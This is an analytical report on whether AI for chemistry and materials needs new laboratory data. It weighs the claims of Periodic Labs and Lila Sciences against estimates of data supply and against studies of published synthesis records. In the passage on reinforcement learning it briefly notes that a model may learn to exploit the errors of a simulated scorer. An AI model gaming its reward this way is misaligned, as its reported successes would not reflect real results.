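# Does scientific AI need new laboratory data? The argument of the autonomous-lab founders and the evidence

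## What the laboratory founders claim

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are American companies that build autonomous laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry out most of the work. Lila, founded in 2023, works on drugs, genetic medicines, catalysts and other materials. Its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, has run several biotechnology companies. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, started Periodic in 2025. Periodic's long-term goal is a superconductor (a material that carries electric current without resistance) that works above the present record of about 135 kelvin (−138 °C) at ordinary pressure.

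Both companies justify the expense of their laboratories with nearly the same argument, which this report calls the founders' argument. They say that today's AI models were trained mostly on public text, which lacks much of the experimental data a model would need to make discoveries in physics, chemistry or biology. This data records what someone tried, under which conditions, and what the instruments measured. The companies conclude that AI needs large volumes of it, and they plan to produce it and keep it private.

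Von Maltzahn said in Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) that with only public data for training, "one hits a ceiling or phase of diminishing returns". Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, wrote in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2026) that "the field of AI has run out of internet data" and named science as the new supply. On the podcast The Frontier in October 2026, Fedus said that anyone who wants to build an AI scientist has to do actual science, and that Periodic considers this non-negotiable, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

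Others have since made the same case. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026, launched a drug-chemistry company in October 2026. He said of chemistry, "The models need to see that data" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a vast body of text and code, split into tokens of about three quarters of an English word each. At every point it predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue text plausibly. Further training for particular tasks, called post-training, makes it usable.

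In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, a podcast transcript from the time of Periodic's launch, Fedus described how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The team first gave the model example requests with the answers it wanted. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The scores came from a reward function trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This function favoured friendly, helpful replies but did not measure whether a calculation was right, which is why, on Fedus's account, early versions of ChatGPT were poor at mathematics. Later models improved partly because developers found better scores, such as verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a proof, a program test or a measurement. To grade an answer to 2 plus 2, for example, a grader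 needs only to know that the correct answer is 4.

Mathematics has advanced so quickly partly because such checks cost little. 机器之心 opens its report with the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all from one unreleased model and some with machine-checkable proofs, and notes that a proof checker settles whether a proof holds. Fedus wants a physical laboratory to provide the same kind of check for materials: "Nature is our RL [reinforcement learning] environment." *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), however, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and resolves only part of the question.

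Between pre-training and post-training, developers can add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on new material to give the model more knowledge. Cubuk said that Periodic takes a model that has already been through pre-training, adds mid-training on physics and chemistry, and finishes with heavy reinforcement learning. Neon, its first released model, has about a trillion parameters and was post-trained on data from Periodic's own laboratory. The founders' argument is therefore about what developers must add to a general-purpose model trained mainly on public text and code, and nobody at either company proposes to do without that text.

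### Five claims

The argument combines five claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The founders say that internet text is finite and that AI developers have used it up. Beam puts the entire internet at about 15 trillion tokens, only a small fraction of them science. Midha (2025), in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, the announcement by Periodic's lead investor, says that the best models had trained on roughly 10 trillion. Whether the stock of text is that small is open to dispute, but it matters less than the prominence of the claim suggests. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, a study for the investment researchers Contrary Research, points out that much of the data a model would need in physics and chemistry was never online. People learn whether a compound superconducts at a given temperature by making it and measuring it, and nobody has run most such experiments, so more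 ordinary text would not supply the missing data.

The founders say that published experimental results are noisy and incomplete. One of Periodic's engineers found that the reported values of a single physical property ranged over many orders of magnitude. Fedus said that a model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. Cubuk said that published values of formation enthalpy, the energy involved in assembling a compound's atoms into their structure, are so noisy that a model trained on them cannot usefully predict the next one. In the October 2026 interview, Fedus added that two groups can run the same experiment and disagree, and that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" leaves out an enormous number of choices. Papers also rarely report negative results, meaning experiments that did not give the hoped-for outcome, so nearly all the experiments a model learns from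 are ones that worked. Fedus contrasted this published record with the decades of protein structures used to train AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Periodic tries to avoid these faults in its own records by storing the hypothesis, procedure and outcome together. 机器之心 reports that the company had scientists wear head cameras in the laboratory for a time, but they disliked it, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

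Von Maltzahn has made the same complaint about drug discovery. Axios reported in September 2025 that billions of dollars of venture capital had gone into AI drug companies without producing an approved medicine. Von Maltzahn's explanation, according to Axios, was that many of those companies had only mined existing research. He may be right, but the lack of approvals is weak evidence for his explanation, because it could also be due to clinical trials, which are slow and often fail whatever the source of the molecule.

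The founders also claim that only a physical test can settle a hypothesis. Fedus asked listeners to imagine a superintelligent system that surveys all of human knowledge, discards what is inconsistent, runs simulations and arrives at a set of possible truths about the world. Without the means to act, it could get no further. Cubuk said that a person put in a room with no chance to try things would not discover anything important either. Cubuk also said, in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), that in solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough". This is the least controversial of the five claims, at least for confirming a result. Yet according to the notes to a 2026 podcast interview with Lila's scientists, Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, Lila's model sometimes skips the experiment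 entirely and is still right. Knowing that it was right requires an independent check, but not necessarily a new experiment for every step.

The founders also argue that science needs a large quantity of data, which only automated laboratories can supply. Beam appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation from AI research that general methods which learn from ever more data tend to beat methods that build in human expertise. In January 2026 Lila reported trillions of tokens of its own, and the notes from Latent Space put the figure at more than 10 trillion. Comparing this with the internet's 15 trillion makes the laboratory's output look larger than it is, because Beam describes Lila's tokens as experimentally verified reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model produces while it works on a problem. A single measurement can underlie thousands of tokens of such text, so the total is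 a poor guide to how many experiments Lila has run. Periodic's experience also fits poorly with the emphasis on quantity, because its bottleneck early on was interpretation. Fedus said that soon after its small laboratory started up, the scientists had more data than they could make sense of and asked for help.

The founders are less explicit about the remaining claim, that whoever owns the data keeps an advantage. They imply it mostly through their vocabulary and business plans. Beam calls Lila's collection a "proprietary scientific corpus" (proprietary data is held by one organisation and not published), and Midha stresses that Periodic's data will exist nowhere else. The hosts of Latent Space asked Beam a question they credit to Sri Kosuri: if you have the data, why do you need the model? A company whose experiments have already found a good drug can just sell the drug. Beam replied that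 training on a broad range of data makes a model better at each particular task, as coding models improved from also training on Shakespeare and recipes.

### No discovery, or slower discovery

The founders move between a strong and a weak version of their argument. In the strong version, AI will make no discoveries in the experimental sciences without large volumes of new experimental data. In the weak version, AI will make discoveries without such data, but the data lead to more, better or earlier ones. In a profile of Lila, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, attributes the strong version to von Maltzahn, saying that real understanding of science has to wait until models carry out experiments and learn from them. In the Bloomberg interview carried by Energy Connects, von Maltzahn spoke of things that would be "slower to impossible" to discover by earlier methods, a phrase that covers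 both versions. Fedus said that a superb coding model will not go on to cure cancer, because it lacks the knowledge, but that it may help a cancer researcher with analysis.

A single clear discovery by a general-purpose model that had no access to new laboratory data would refute the strong version of the claim. It would not refute the weak version, because the same model might have done better with the data. Testing the weak version requires comparing models with and without the extra data, at similar cost, on problems new to all of them.

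Cubuk offered an argument that connects the two. As a training set grows, a model's error on problems like those in the set tends to fall as a power law, error = a × D^(−b), where D is the amount of data and a and b are constants. Error on problems unlike the training set also falls as a power law, but often with a smaller b. Halving the error requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/b). For illustration, that means about ten times as much data if b is 0.3 and about a million times as much if b is 0.05. A model with the smaller exponent does improve, so the strong version is, strictly speaking, false of it, but Cubuk estimates that the wait could run to centuries. Cubuk therefore recommends making the training data resemble the problem one cares about.

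That is a good reason to gather relevant data, but it doesn't show that the exponent is so small for today's general-purpose models on a given chemistry problem. That has to be measured. The argument also fits poorly with Lila's strategy, which relies on knowledge transferring widely, for instance from drug-like molecules to the porous crystals that capture carbon dioxide. If it does, what models have learned from public text should transfer well too, and each field needs less new data. Fedus treats the extent of transfer as unsettled and asks how much training on superconductors would help with magnets or fluid flow.

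### Four jobs for experimental data

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "data", because an experiment can serve an AI system in four ways. Its written record can be text for pre-training or mid-training. Its result can be a labelled example, a pair of input and correct output from which a model learns to predict. It can also supply a verifiable reward in reinforcement learning, or it can test one hypothesis without training a model. Lila Sciences' *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* describes at least two of these uses for the company's experiments, which generate tokens for the next generation of the model and act as "verifiers" that return a reward.

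A general-purpose model might propose a composition and heat treatment for a new jet-engine alloy that must stay strong at 900 °C without cracking. To test that one hypothesis, a laboratory would cast the alloy, cut perhaps five specimens and pull them apart in a furnace. Those five measurements may be enough to reject the idea or justify a longer trial.

Suppose the engineers want a model that predicts an alloy's strength from its composition and treatment. To train it, they need labelled examples. A few hundred or a few thousand may be enough for one familiar family of alloys, and a broader family needs more. The examples need to include weak alloys, because a model trained only on strong ones can't learn which compositions and treatments produce weak ones.

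Reinforcement learning differs in that every attempt needs a score. A modest run with 100 rounds of 64 proposals each would require 6,400 castings. Cubuk likes this use of the laboratory because strength and toughness are signals that are hard for a model to game. A simulation or a predictive model can provide most of the scores and so reduce the number of castings, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the substitute's errors, and real measurements are still needed to catch them. Fedus described this arrangement for Periodic, with agents using simulators as tools and experiments correcting the simulators' errors.

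Pre-training needs far more text than any of this would produce. If a full written record of one casting and its tests is 2,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would take 500 million castings. A laboratory that made a thousand a day would need almost 1,400 years. Raw files from microscopes and X-ray instruments would add tokens without adding castings, as would reasoning text of the kind that makes up Lila's corpus. Mid-training, the stage at which Periodic adds crystal structures and descriptions of how materials were made, needs far less than a trillion tokens.

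The demand thus ranges from a single casting to 500 million, and the founders' argument changes as the number grows. Nobody disputes that an engine maker will want to test an alloy before flying it. If that test counts as "new experimental data", the strong version of the claim is true but trivial, and it doesn't support a demand for large volumes of data. The imagined superintelligence that cannot act would need some kind of laboratory, but not necessarily one that produces trillions of tokens of training data, because a few well-chosen experiments might be enough. The case for volume therefore has to rest on the other three jobs, which requires evidence that models learn something from many experiments that they cannot get from public records, simulation or better reasoning.

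### What the founders and investors stand to gain

The people who make this argument have a commercial interest in it. In an Andreessen Horowitz podcast interview republished by The Cognitive Revolution, Fedus said that Periodic will make money from AI assistants for engineers in space, defence and semiconductors, industries with very large research budgets. According to Contrary Research, Lila plans to pass its discoveries to partners through licences and collaborations. Daniel Adamson, whose firm Collective Global co-led Lila's $235 million round, called the company "an IP factory par excellence" and liked the prospect of it building up patents while rivals cannot see what it is developing.

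Investors backed the argument before there were many results to support it. Felicis, the first firm to commit money to Periodic, recalls that it had to wait to sign because the company had no name and did not yet legally exist. Felicis had been persuaded by the vision, the team and a remark Fedus made on a walk: "In order to do science, you have to do real science." Andreessen Horowitz then led a $300 million round, with Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among the other investors, at an expected valuation of $1 billion before the new money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). By May 2026 Periodic was raising at least $500 million more at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*, an AI-written digest of a Forbes report. The new investment vehicle of Anjney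 Midha, who had written the Andreessen Horowitz announcement, led that round.

Lila's valuation has followed a similar path. It was just over $1.3 billion in October 2025, when the company had raised a total of $550 million, according to Reuters (Hu, 2025, *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*). Eight months later, Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion at a valuation of about $8.5 billion, according to Bloomberg (*Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation*, 2026). Some of its backers are also suppliers or customers. Nvidia has invested in Lila and provides the computing technology Lila uses to train its models. Amazon, which published the AWS profile, committed up to $100 million on 1 December 2026 to a programme that pairs its researchers with Lila's laboratories, according to Newsroom America.

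The founders' argument could be right even though they have a commercial interest in it. Fedus and Cubuk left senior posts at leading AI companies to act on it, and Zitnik's account of slow and costly verification in biomedicine agrees with part of it. But that interest is a stronger reason to doubt some of their claims than others. Outsiders can check whether the published record is noisy, and a company gains little by inventing the problem. Valuations in the billions depend much more on the claims about data volume and ownership, about which the founders have so far published the least. Some organisations accept the need for new data without concluding that someone must own them. In October 2026 the research organisation Biohub, two US government agencies and partners including Google DeepMind and Meta committed $1.8 billion to biological data for training AI, which they will make openly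 available (Biohub, *Open data for predictive AI models of biology*, 2026).

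## Arguments about what can be learned without new experiments

The claim that text has run out is the easiest of the five to check, because others have counted the text. Midha's figure of 10 trillion tokens was the size of a training set, but Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) gives it as the total amount of text on the internet. Beam's figure of 15 trillion tokens for "the entire internet" also matches the size of a training set, the one used for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024.

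The internet holds far more than either figure. In *Will we run out of data*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and counted roughly four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because much of that text is poor, they judged that developers could use only 10 to 40% of it after removing duplicates, but that they could usefully train a model on good text several times. After both adjustments, the research group's summary, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times Beam's figure.

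Epoch AI once held a view close to the founders'. In 2022 it estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that good training data was an even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The finding that training on the same data repeatedly does little harm raised it by a further factor of two to five.

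The amount of text available from the internet depends heavily on how it is filtered. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from pre-2023 material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 3.8 trillion after filtering and removing duplicates. The full set is 16 times Beam's figure for the size of the internet, while the filtered set is a quarter of that figure.

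Even so, demand for training text is catching up with supply. Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend* lists Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, at 36 trillion tokens, and finds that training sets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a set that size would pass 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. So the founders' numbers are wrong by an order of magnitude, but public text is growing more slowly than demand for it. Epoch AI calculates that developers limited to 300 trillion tokens could still make gains by enlarging their models, equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in computing power, before progress levelled off.

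### How models improve without more human text

Developers have already begun training models on synthetic data, which is generated by other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes six open models, four of which share a training set of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the project's pre-training tokens are synthetic. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second among comparable open models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software tools. Its main weakness is expert-level scientific reasoning. The founders might expect this weakness, but the tests that show it use written problems that can be answered without a laboratory.

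*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) isolates the effect of synthetic text in a smaller experiment, which trained a model of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of real text. With the best settings and repeated passes over that text, the model's prediction error fell to 3.55. Adding rephrased versions of the same documents lowered the error further, and it kept falling as the number of rephrasings grew. The rephrasing model had learned from trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may be its knowledge passing to the smaller model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) found that the variety gained by changing the rewriting model's instructions levels off at about 20 billion tokens.

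The data processing inequality, a theorem, states that processing data cannot add information about its source. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play by playing against itself, starting from only the rules of the game. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. Real learners have limited computing power and do learn from them. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose valuing data by the structure that such a learner can extract from it.

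Generated text can teach a model what follows from the text's sources, which may be a great deal, but it can't answer questions those sources leave open. For example, the published metallurgy literature doesn't determine the strength of an alloy that nobody has cast, except to the extent that a computer can calculate it from known physics.

Reinforcement learning does add outside information through the score, but very little. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that the usual algorithms take in about one bit per attempt, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which would provide about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens, at roughly one bit per token, offers almost three million times as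 much.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that so little is enough because every bit of the score concerns success at the task, while most of what pre-training teaches concerns the exact wording of the next token. The essay adds that the model learns almost nothing if all its attempts fail, so it must already succeed some of the time, and developers use mid-training to bring it to that point.

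If this is right, a laboratory that supplies rewards may need only a modest number of well-chosen measurements, which weakens the argument for collecting data in large volumes. It also explains why Periodic puts physics and chemistry into mid-training first, because a model that almost never proposes a workable material would waste the laboratory's time.

### What Lila's trillions of tokens contain

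Lila reports about ten times as many tokens as all academic articles contain, based on a rough estimate of 1 trillion for the articles in Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024). Lila's tokens are reasoning traces, generated entirely by AI models according to *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), a newsletter by an investor in Lila. Text of that kind is easy to produce in bulk. Thompson's *Output per frontier AI model* (2026) quotes a December 2025 estimate that a single AI company might generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day.

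Beam's post doesn't give the number of measurements behind the traces. If a trace averages 5,000 tokens, ten trillion tokens would make two billion traces. That would be an average of 2,000 traces per measurement if Lila had made a million measurements, or 200 if it had made ten million.

The traces may still be valuable. A measurement might record that a catalyst failed, and a trace could link the failure to the catalyst's composition and include a proposed change. If rephrased web pages help a small model, experimental results with reasoning added may help a large one. However, a measurement that confirms a prediction doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it, and according to Latent Space's notes on the Lila interview, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of how it reached its answer.

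*LILA's ADVANCED AI*, a page on Lila Sciences' website, calls science "the ultimate token generator" because every experiment produces data that has never existed before. But a random-number generator also produces new data, so novelty alone doesn't make data useful to a model. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of random access keys, which are new and impossible to predict but teach a model almost nothing reusable.

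### How much one experiment can teach

Information theory limits how much an experiment can contribute to a given question. An experiment that identifies one of N equally likely outcomes supplies log₂ N bits. For 1,000 outcomes, that is about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities can single out one case in 1,024.

Suppose an X-ray measurement determines which of 1,000 candidate crystal structures a powder has, and the instrument saves a file of 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. The file provides at most 10 bits of information about the structure. If the scientists already thought one structure was 90% likely and the other 999 were equally unlikely, it would provide about 1.5 bits on average. The rest of the file is noise, repetition and information on other questions, such as the size of the grains. Those questions are a good reason to keep the file,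 but its size doesn't show how many of them scientists could use it to answer.

How much a laboratory learns from an experiment also depends on what it records. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs on a simple task, learning a hidden number between 1 and N. A learner that is shown the number needs to see it only once, while one that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of guesses proportional to N. Similarly, a laboratory learns more from a casting if it records the stress at which the alloy broke than if it records only that it failed.

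### When existing data cannot decide

The best argument for new experiments has nothing to do with quantity. Several theories can fit every observation made so far, a situation philosophers of science call the underdetermination of theory by data. Bayes' rule shows why more thought may not help. For two theories A and B and evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

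The left side is the odds between the theories after the evidence, and the last bracket is the odds before it. If both theories make the evidence equally probable, the middle bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. A better reasoner may start from better odds, for instance by noticing that one theory conflicts with well-tested physics, but it still can't use this evidence to decide between the theories.

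*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes an altered antibody that gives no detectable signal of binding to its target. The antibody may bind weakly, the cells may have made too little of it, or it may fold into an unstable shape. Any of these would explain the missing signal, so to choose between them, someone has to measure how much antibody the cells made and whether it holds its shape.

The underdetermination argument is sound, and it supports the founders' claim that physical tests are needed. Villalobos and colleagues, who do not sell laboratories, also think that models will probably have to learn from the real world, including from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. But choosing between theories that fit the existing data requires a measurement for which they predict different results, and one may be enough. Any number of measurements for which they predict the same result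 would leave the relative odds of the theories unchanged.

People can also easily overestimate how often science is stuck in this way, because existing data can hold answers that nobody has noticed. Ding cites a project in which Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old records from mass spectrometers, instruments that identify molecules by their mass. They were looking for unrecognised reactions and products, and further experiments confirmed some of their finds. Even the blank antibody result can become informative later, once researchers have measured production and stability in other variants and have a better idea of which explanation is likely.

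The mass spectrometer project gives each side some support. Its answers were already in stored instrument records, so it needed new experiments only to confirm them. But such records are mostly absent from the public text used to train general-purpose models. AI's recent results in mathematics needed no observations at all, though they are weak evidence of how many answers in chemistry or biology are already on file.

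### Replacing experiments with prediction

Better prediction can eliminate most of the experiments in a search, but some are still needed. If each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p tests on average. That is 1,000 tests at a hit rate of 0.1% and 10 tests at a hit rate of 10%. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 2,995 tests at the lower rate and 29 at the higher rate.

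A model that raises the hit rate from 0.1% to 10% cuts the average number of tests needed for a first success from 1,000 to 10. Raising the rate from 10% to 100% saves only nine more, and one test is always needed to confirm that the candidate works. Where hit rates are already high, a model can save few tests. In another case that Ding cites, a model trained on old records of materials synthesis recommended conditions that succeeded 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions chosen by human experts. This reduces the average number of tests to a first success from 1.28 to 1.12.

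The calculation treats the candidates as independent, but candidates from a single model may share its errors and all fail together. The remaining tests also guard against this problem. Ding notes that the developers of BindCraft, a protein design program, screened candidates with the structure predictor AlphaFold3, and a substantial proportion of those that passed were false positives.

None of this settles whether the better predictions should come from public records, simulation or a company's own experiments. If a laboratory has to run 5,000 experiments to train the model that raises the hit rate from 0.1% to 10%, the model saves 990 tests per search, and the total saving exceeds 5,000 only during the sixth search. For a single search, testing at random would have taken fewer experiments. The case for large volumes of experimental data therefore depends on how far the data transfer from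 one problem to the next, which Fedus regards as unsettled.

### Choosing experiments

A laboratory can also learn more from each test by choosing it well. Suppose an alloy cracks above some temperature, which could be any of 1,000 settings one degree apart. An engineer who tests the middle setting learns which half contains the threshold, then tests the middle of that half, and finds the threshold in ten tests. Ten tests at random settings would narrow it only to a span of about 170 degrees on average. Ten results collected from published papers could be even less useful, because if researchers reported only specimens that held, every result would lie below the threshold and the data would give no upper limit.

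The engineer's tests are efficient because either result is plausible in each. *Bits per sample* gives the maximum information from a pass-or-fail test with probability p of success as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. That is 0.011 bits at a success rate of 0.1%, 0.47 at 10%, and 1 at 50%. A thousand tests with a 0.1% chance of success can therefore provide about as much information as eleven with a 50% chance.

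Automated systems already use this principle. CAMEO, which Ding describes, maps how a material's crystal structure varies with its composition while it searches for the composition with the best properties. It can choose a measurement for the information it might provide, even when another composition looks more promising. An archive doesn't allow this, because it holds only experiments that other people chose. This gives the founders a good reason to want their own laboratory, or at least access to one that runs experiments on request. However, a laboratory run this way might produce less data than one that measures everything it can.

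Choosing experiments one at a time takes longer, because each choice has to wait for the previous result. If the cracking test takes a month, the engineer's ten tests take ten months, whereas a laboratory with a thousand furnaces could try every setting at once and finish in one. According to the notes from Latent Space, Lila favors fast successive rounds over big, noisy screens that test many things at once. Its scientists apparently care more about choosing the next experiment than one would guess from the company's token counts.

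## Studies of how well published papers record experiments

Chemists were complaining about the published record years before Periodic existed, and several groups have measured its faults. Most of their work concerns solid-state synthesis and organic synthesis. In solid-state synthesis, chemists make ceramics and similar materials by grinding powders together and baking them. In organic synthesis, they join small carbon-based molecules into larger ones, such as drugs.

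### Recipes for making materials

Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun belonged to a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that tried to turn published recipes into training data. Sun and David (2024) look back on the attempt in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*. The group collected 4.2 million papers published since 2000, and its software found about 53,500 paragraphs on solid-state synthesis. For each paragraph, the software tried to extract the starting powders, the heating steps and the product, and to write a balanced chemical equation. It succeeded with 28% of them. An enlarged 2020 version of the dataset has 31,782 recipes.

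Better software would have recovered only some of the lost paragraphs. The group checked 100 of them by hand and found that 30 did not list all the starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction.

Papers also leave out practical know-how. Chemists told Sun and David that oxynitrides, compounds of metals with oxygen and nitrogen, can be easier to make in winter than in summer, that calcium carbonate may crystallise differently in a metal container than in a plastic one, and that the way someone grinds a powder by hand can affect how well a battery material performs. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how often these details decide the result. David, Sun and Coley (2023), in *The promise and pitfalls of AI for molecular and materials synthesis*, call such details "unknown unknowns", because a chemist who doesn't suspect that humidity matters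 has no reason to write it down.

The recipes also cover a narrow range of materials. The 31,782 entries include only 4,855 combinations of elements, and 91.5% of them are for oxides. Chemists know of compounds in 532 systems of two metals and sulfur, some of them promising for batteries and solar cells, but the dataset has recipes for only 72 of these systems.

Even where recipes are plentiful, they resemble each other. The dataset has 237 recipes for YBCO, a superconductor known since 1987, and its close relatives. About 80% of them use barium carbonate as the source of barium. It breaks down only at high temperatures, so chemists have to bake the mixture for many hours, regrind it and bake it again. In 2001 a one-page article in a teaching journal reported that the reaction is much faster with barium peroxide, and Sun and colleagues later used the peroxide to make superconducting YBCO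 in 25 minutes. The dataset lacks the 2001 recipe, and a model trained on it would be unlikely to suggest the peroxide.

Researchers did train such models. One predicted heating temperatures to within 100 °C of the published value half the time. Another proposed five sets of starting materials for each complex oxide it was tested on, and the published set was among the five for 82% of the oxides. But agreement with the literature shows only that a model can predict what chemists do. Chemists often leave a reaction in the furnace overnight, so a model's recommendation of 24 hours may reflect their working hours rather than the time the reaction needs. These were small statistical models, now several years old, so their results are weak evidence of what a current general-purpose model could do with the same papers.

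Sun learned more from the dataset by searching for unusual recipes. Most published recipes use common powders, a round temperature, and 12 or 24 hours in the furnace. Sun reasoned that chemists who report odd ingredients, or a temperature of 835 °C, had probably tried the simple version and failed. One such recipe was for strontium iron molybdate. Baking all the ingredients together had produced a persistent by-product of strontium and molybdenum, so the chemists combined the strontium with the iron first and added the molybdenum afterwards.

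Sun and colleagues used a public database of calculated energies to work out why this helps. Grains of powder touch in pairs, and the pair that reacts most strongly tends to react first. If strontium reacts with molybdenum first, the by-product uses up 93% of the energy available for the whole reaction, and the last step stalls. Combining strontium with iron first uses up only 25%. The team found 20 more recipes in the dataset that followed the same strategy, then tested the strategy in a robotic laboratory on 35 known oxides, where it often beat the standard ingredients. Several of the best ingredients in that test appear nowhere in the dataset, so a model that imitates its recipes would have missed them. The rule is less reliable for sulfides and for compounds made only of metals.

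In this case, the researchers drew a new principle from published papers and needed new experiments only to test it. The chemists who reported the two-step route to strontium iron molybdate had also described their failed attempt, but the extraction software did not cover that part of the paper. In 2024, Sun and David doubted that language models could infer such a principle, partly because the models could not look up reaction energies. That reason no longer holds for systems like Periodic's, whose agents use simulators as tools.

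Later work has extracted much more from the same literature. For *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model* (2025), Lee, Cruse and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read abstracts, results and discussions as well as recipes. They collected 80,806 syntheses, and the papers reported an unwanted by-product in 18,869 of them (23%). So Fedus exaggerates in saying that everything one sees online worked. However, an impure product is a mild failure, and papers rarely mention attempts that produced nothing useful.

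The larger dataset allows comparisons across papers. Of 91 reports of making the ceramic Ti₃AlC₂ from its plain elements, 52 describe a pure product, compared with 32 of the 34 that started from two ready-made carbides. Of 221 reports of making bismuth ferrite from the same two oxides, 107 describe a pure product. Lee and colleagues think such disagreement points to conditions that nobody recorded, which supports Fedus's remark that two groups can run the same experiment and get different results.

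### Popular conditions and good conditions

A Suzuki coupling joins two carbon-based molecules using a palladium catalyst. The chemist must choose a solvent and a base (a substance that neutralises acid), and the best choice depends on the molecules. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues tried to predict the best choice from 16,748 published examples. They sorted the bases into seven classes and the solvents into six, then compared neural networks with always choosing the most popular class, regardless of the molecules.

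The popularity rule matched the published base 77% of the time, and the best network matched it 81% of the time. Beker and colleagues conclude that machine learning did not do significantly better than popularity. That is fair for bases but too harsh for solvents, where the best network's first guess matched the published choice 52% of the time, compared with 30% for the rule. With three guesses each, the gap for solvents narrows to 81% for the network and 76% for the rule.

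These scores again measure agreement with the literature, so a model that found a better solvent than the chemists had used would score lower for it. Another test in the study avoids this problem. Beker and colleagues found 316 pairs of reactions in which chemists had combined the same two molecules under different conditions and got clearly different yields (the share of the possible product actually obtained). Three models from earlier research picked the better conditions in 35%, 47% and 51% of the pairs, and the popularity rule did so in 44%, while random guessing would average 50%.

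One likely reason is that chemists had published few poor results to compare with the good ones. The average yield in the data was 77%. Predicting 77% for every reaction gave an average error of 16.3 percentage points, and the best of the team's own models only reduced this to 15.6. The researchers also checked random samples of 50 entries and estimated that about 10% of those from Reaxys, a commercial database, were faulty, as were up to half of those that software had extracted from US patents.

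The study shows that the methods of 2022 could not learn from tables of published reactions which conditions work better. The networks were given only molecular structures and reaction conditions, not the chemists' explanations, so the study doesn't show that the papers lack this information. The finding also doesn't apply to every question about reactions. Beker and colleagues point out that models trained on published data do well at predicting where on a molecule certain reactions will occur, which depends on the molecule's structure rather than on chemists' habits.

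The published yields for Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which join carbon to nitrogen, are also skewed toward high values, according to *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald-Hartwig Coupling Reactions* (2022) reports that the top three suggestions from models trained on in-house electronic notebooks were right about 90% of the time. That figure means little without the score from always suggesting the most popular options. In Beker's Suzuki data, naming the three most popular classes of base was right 94% of the time.

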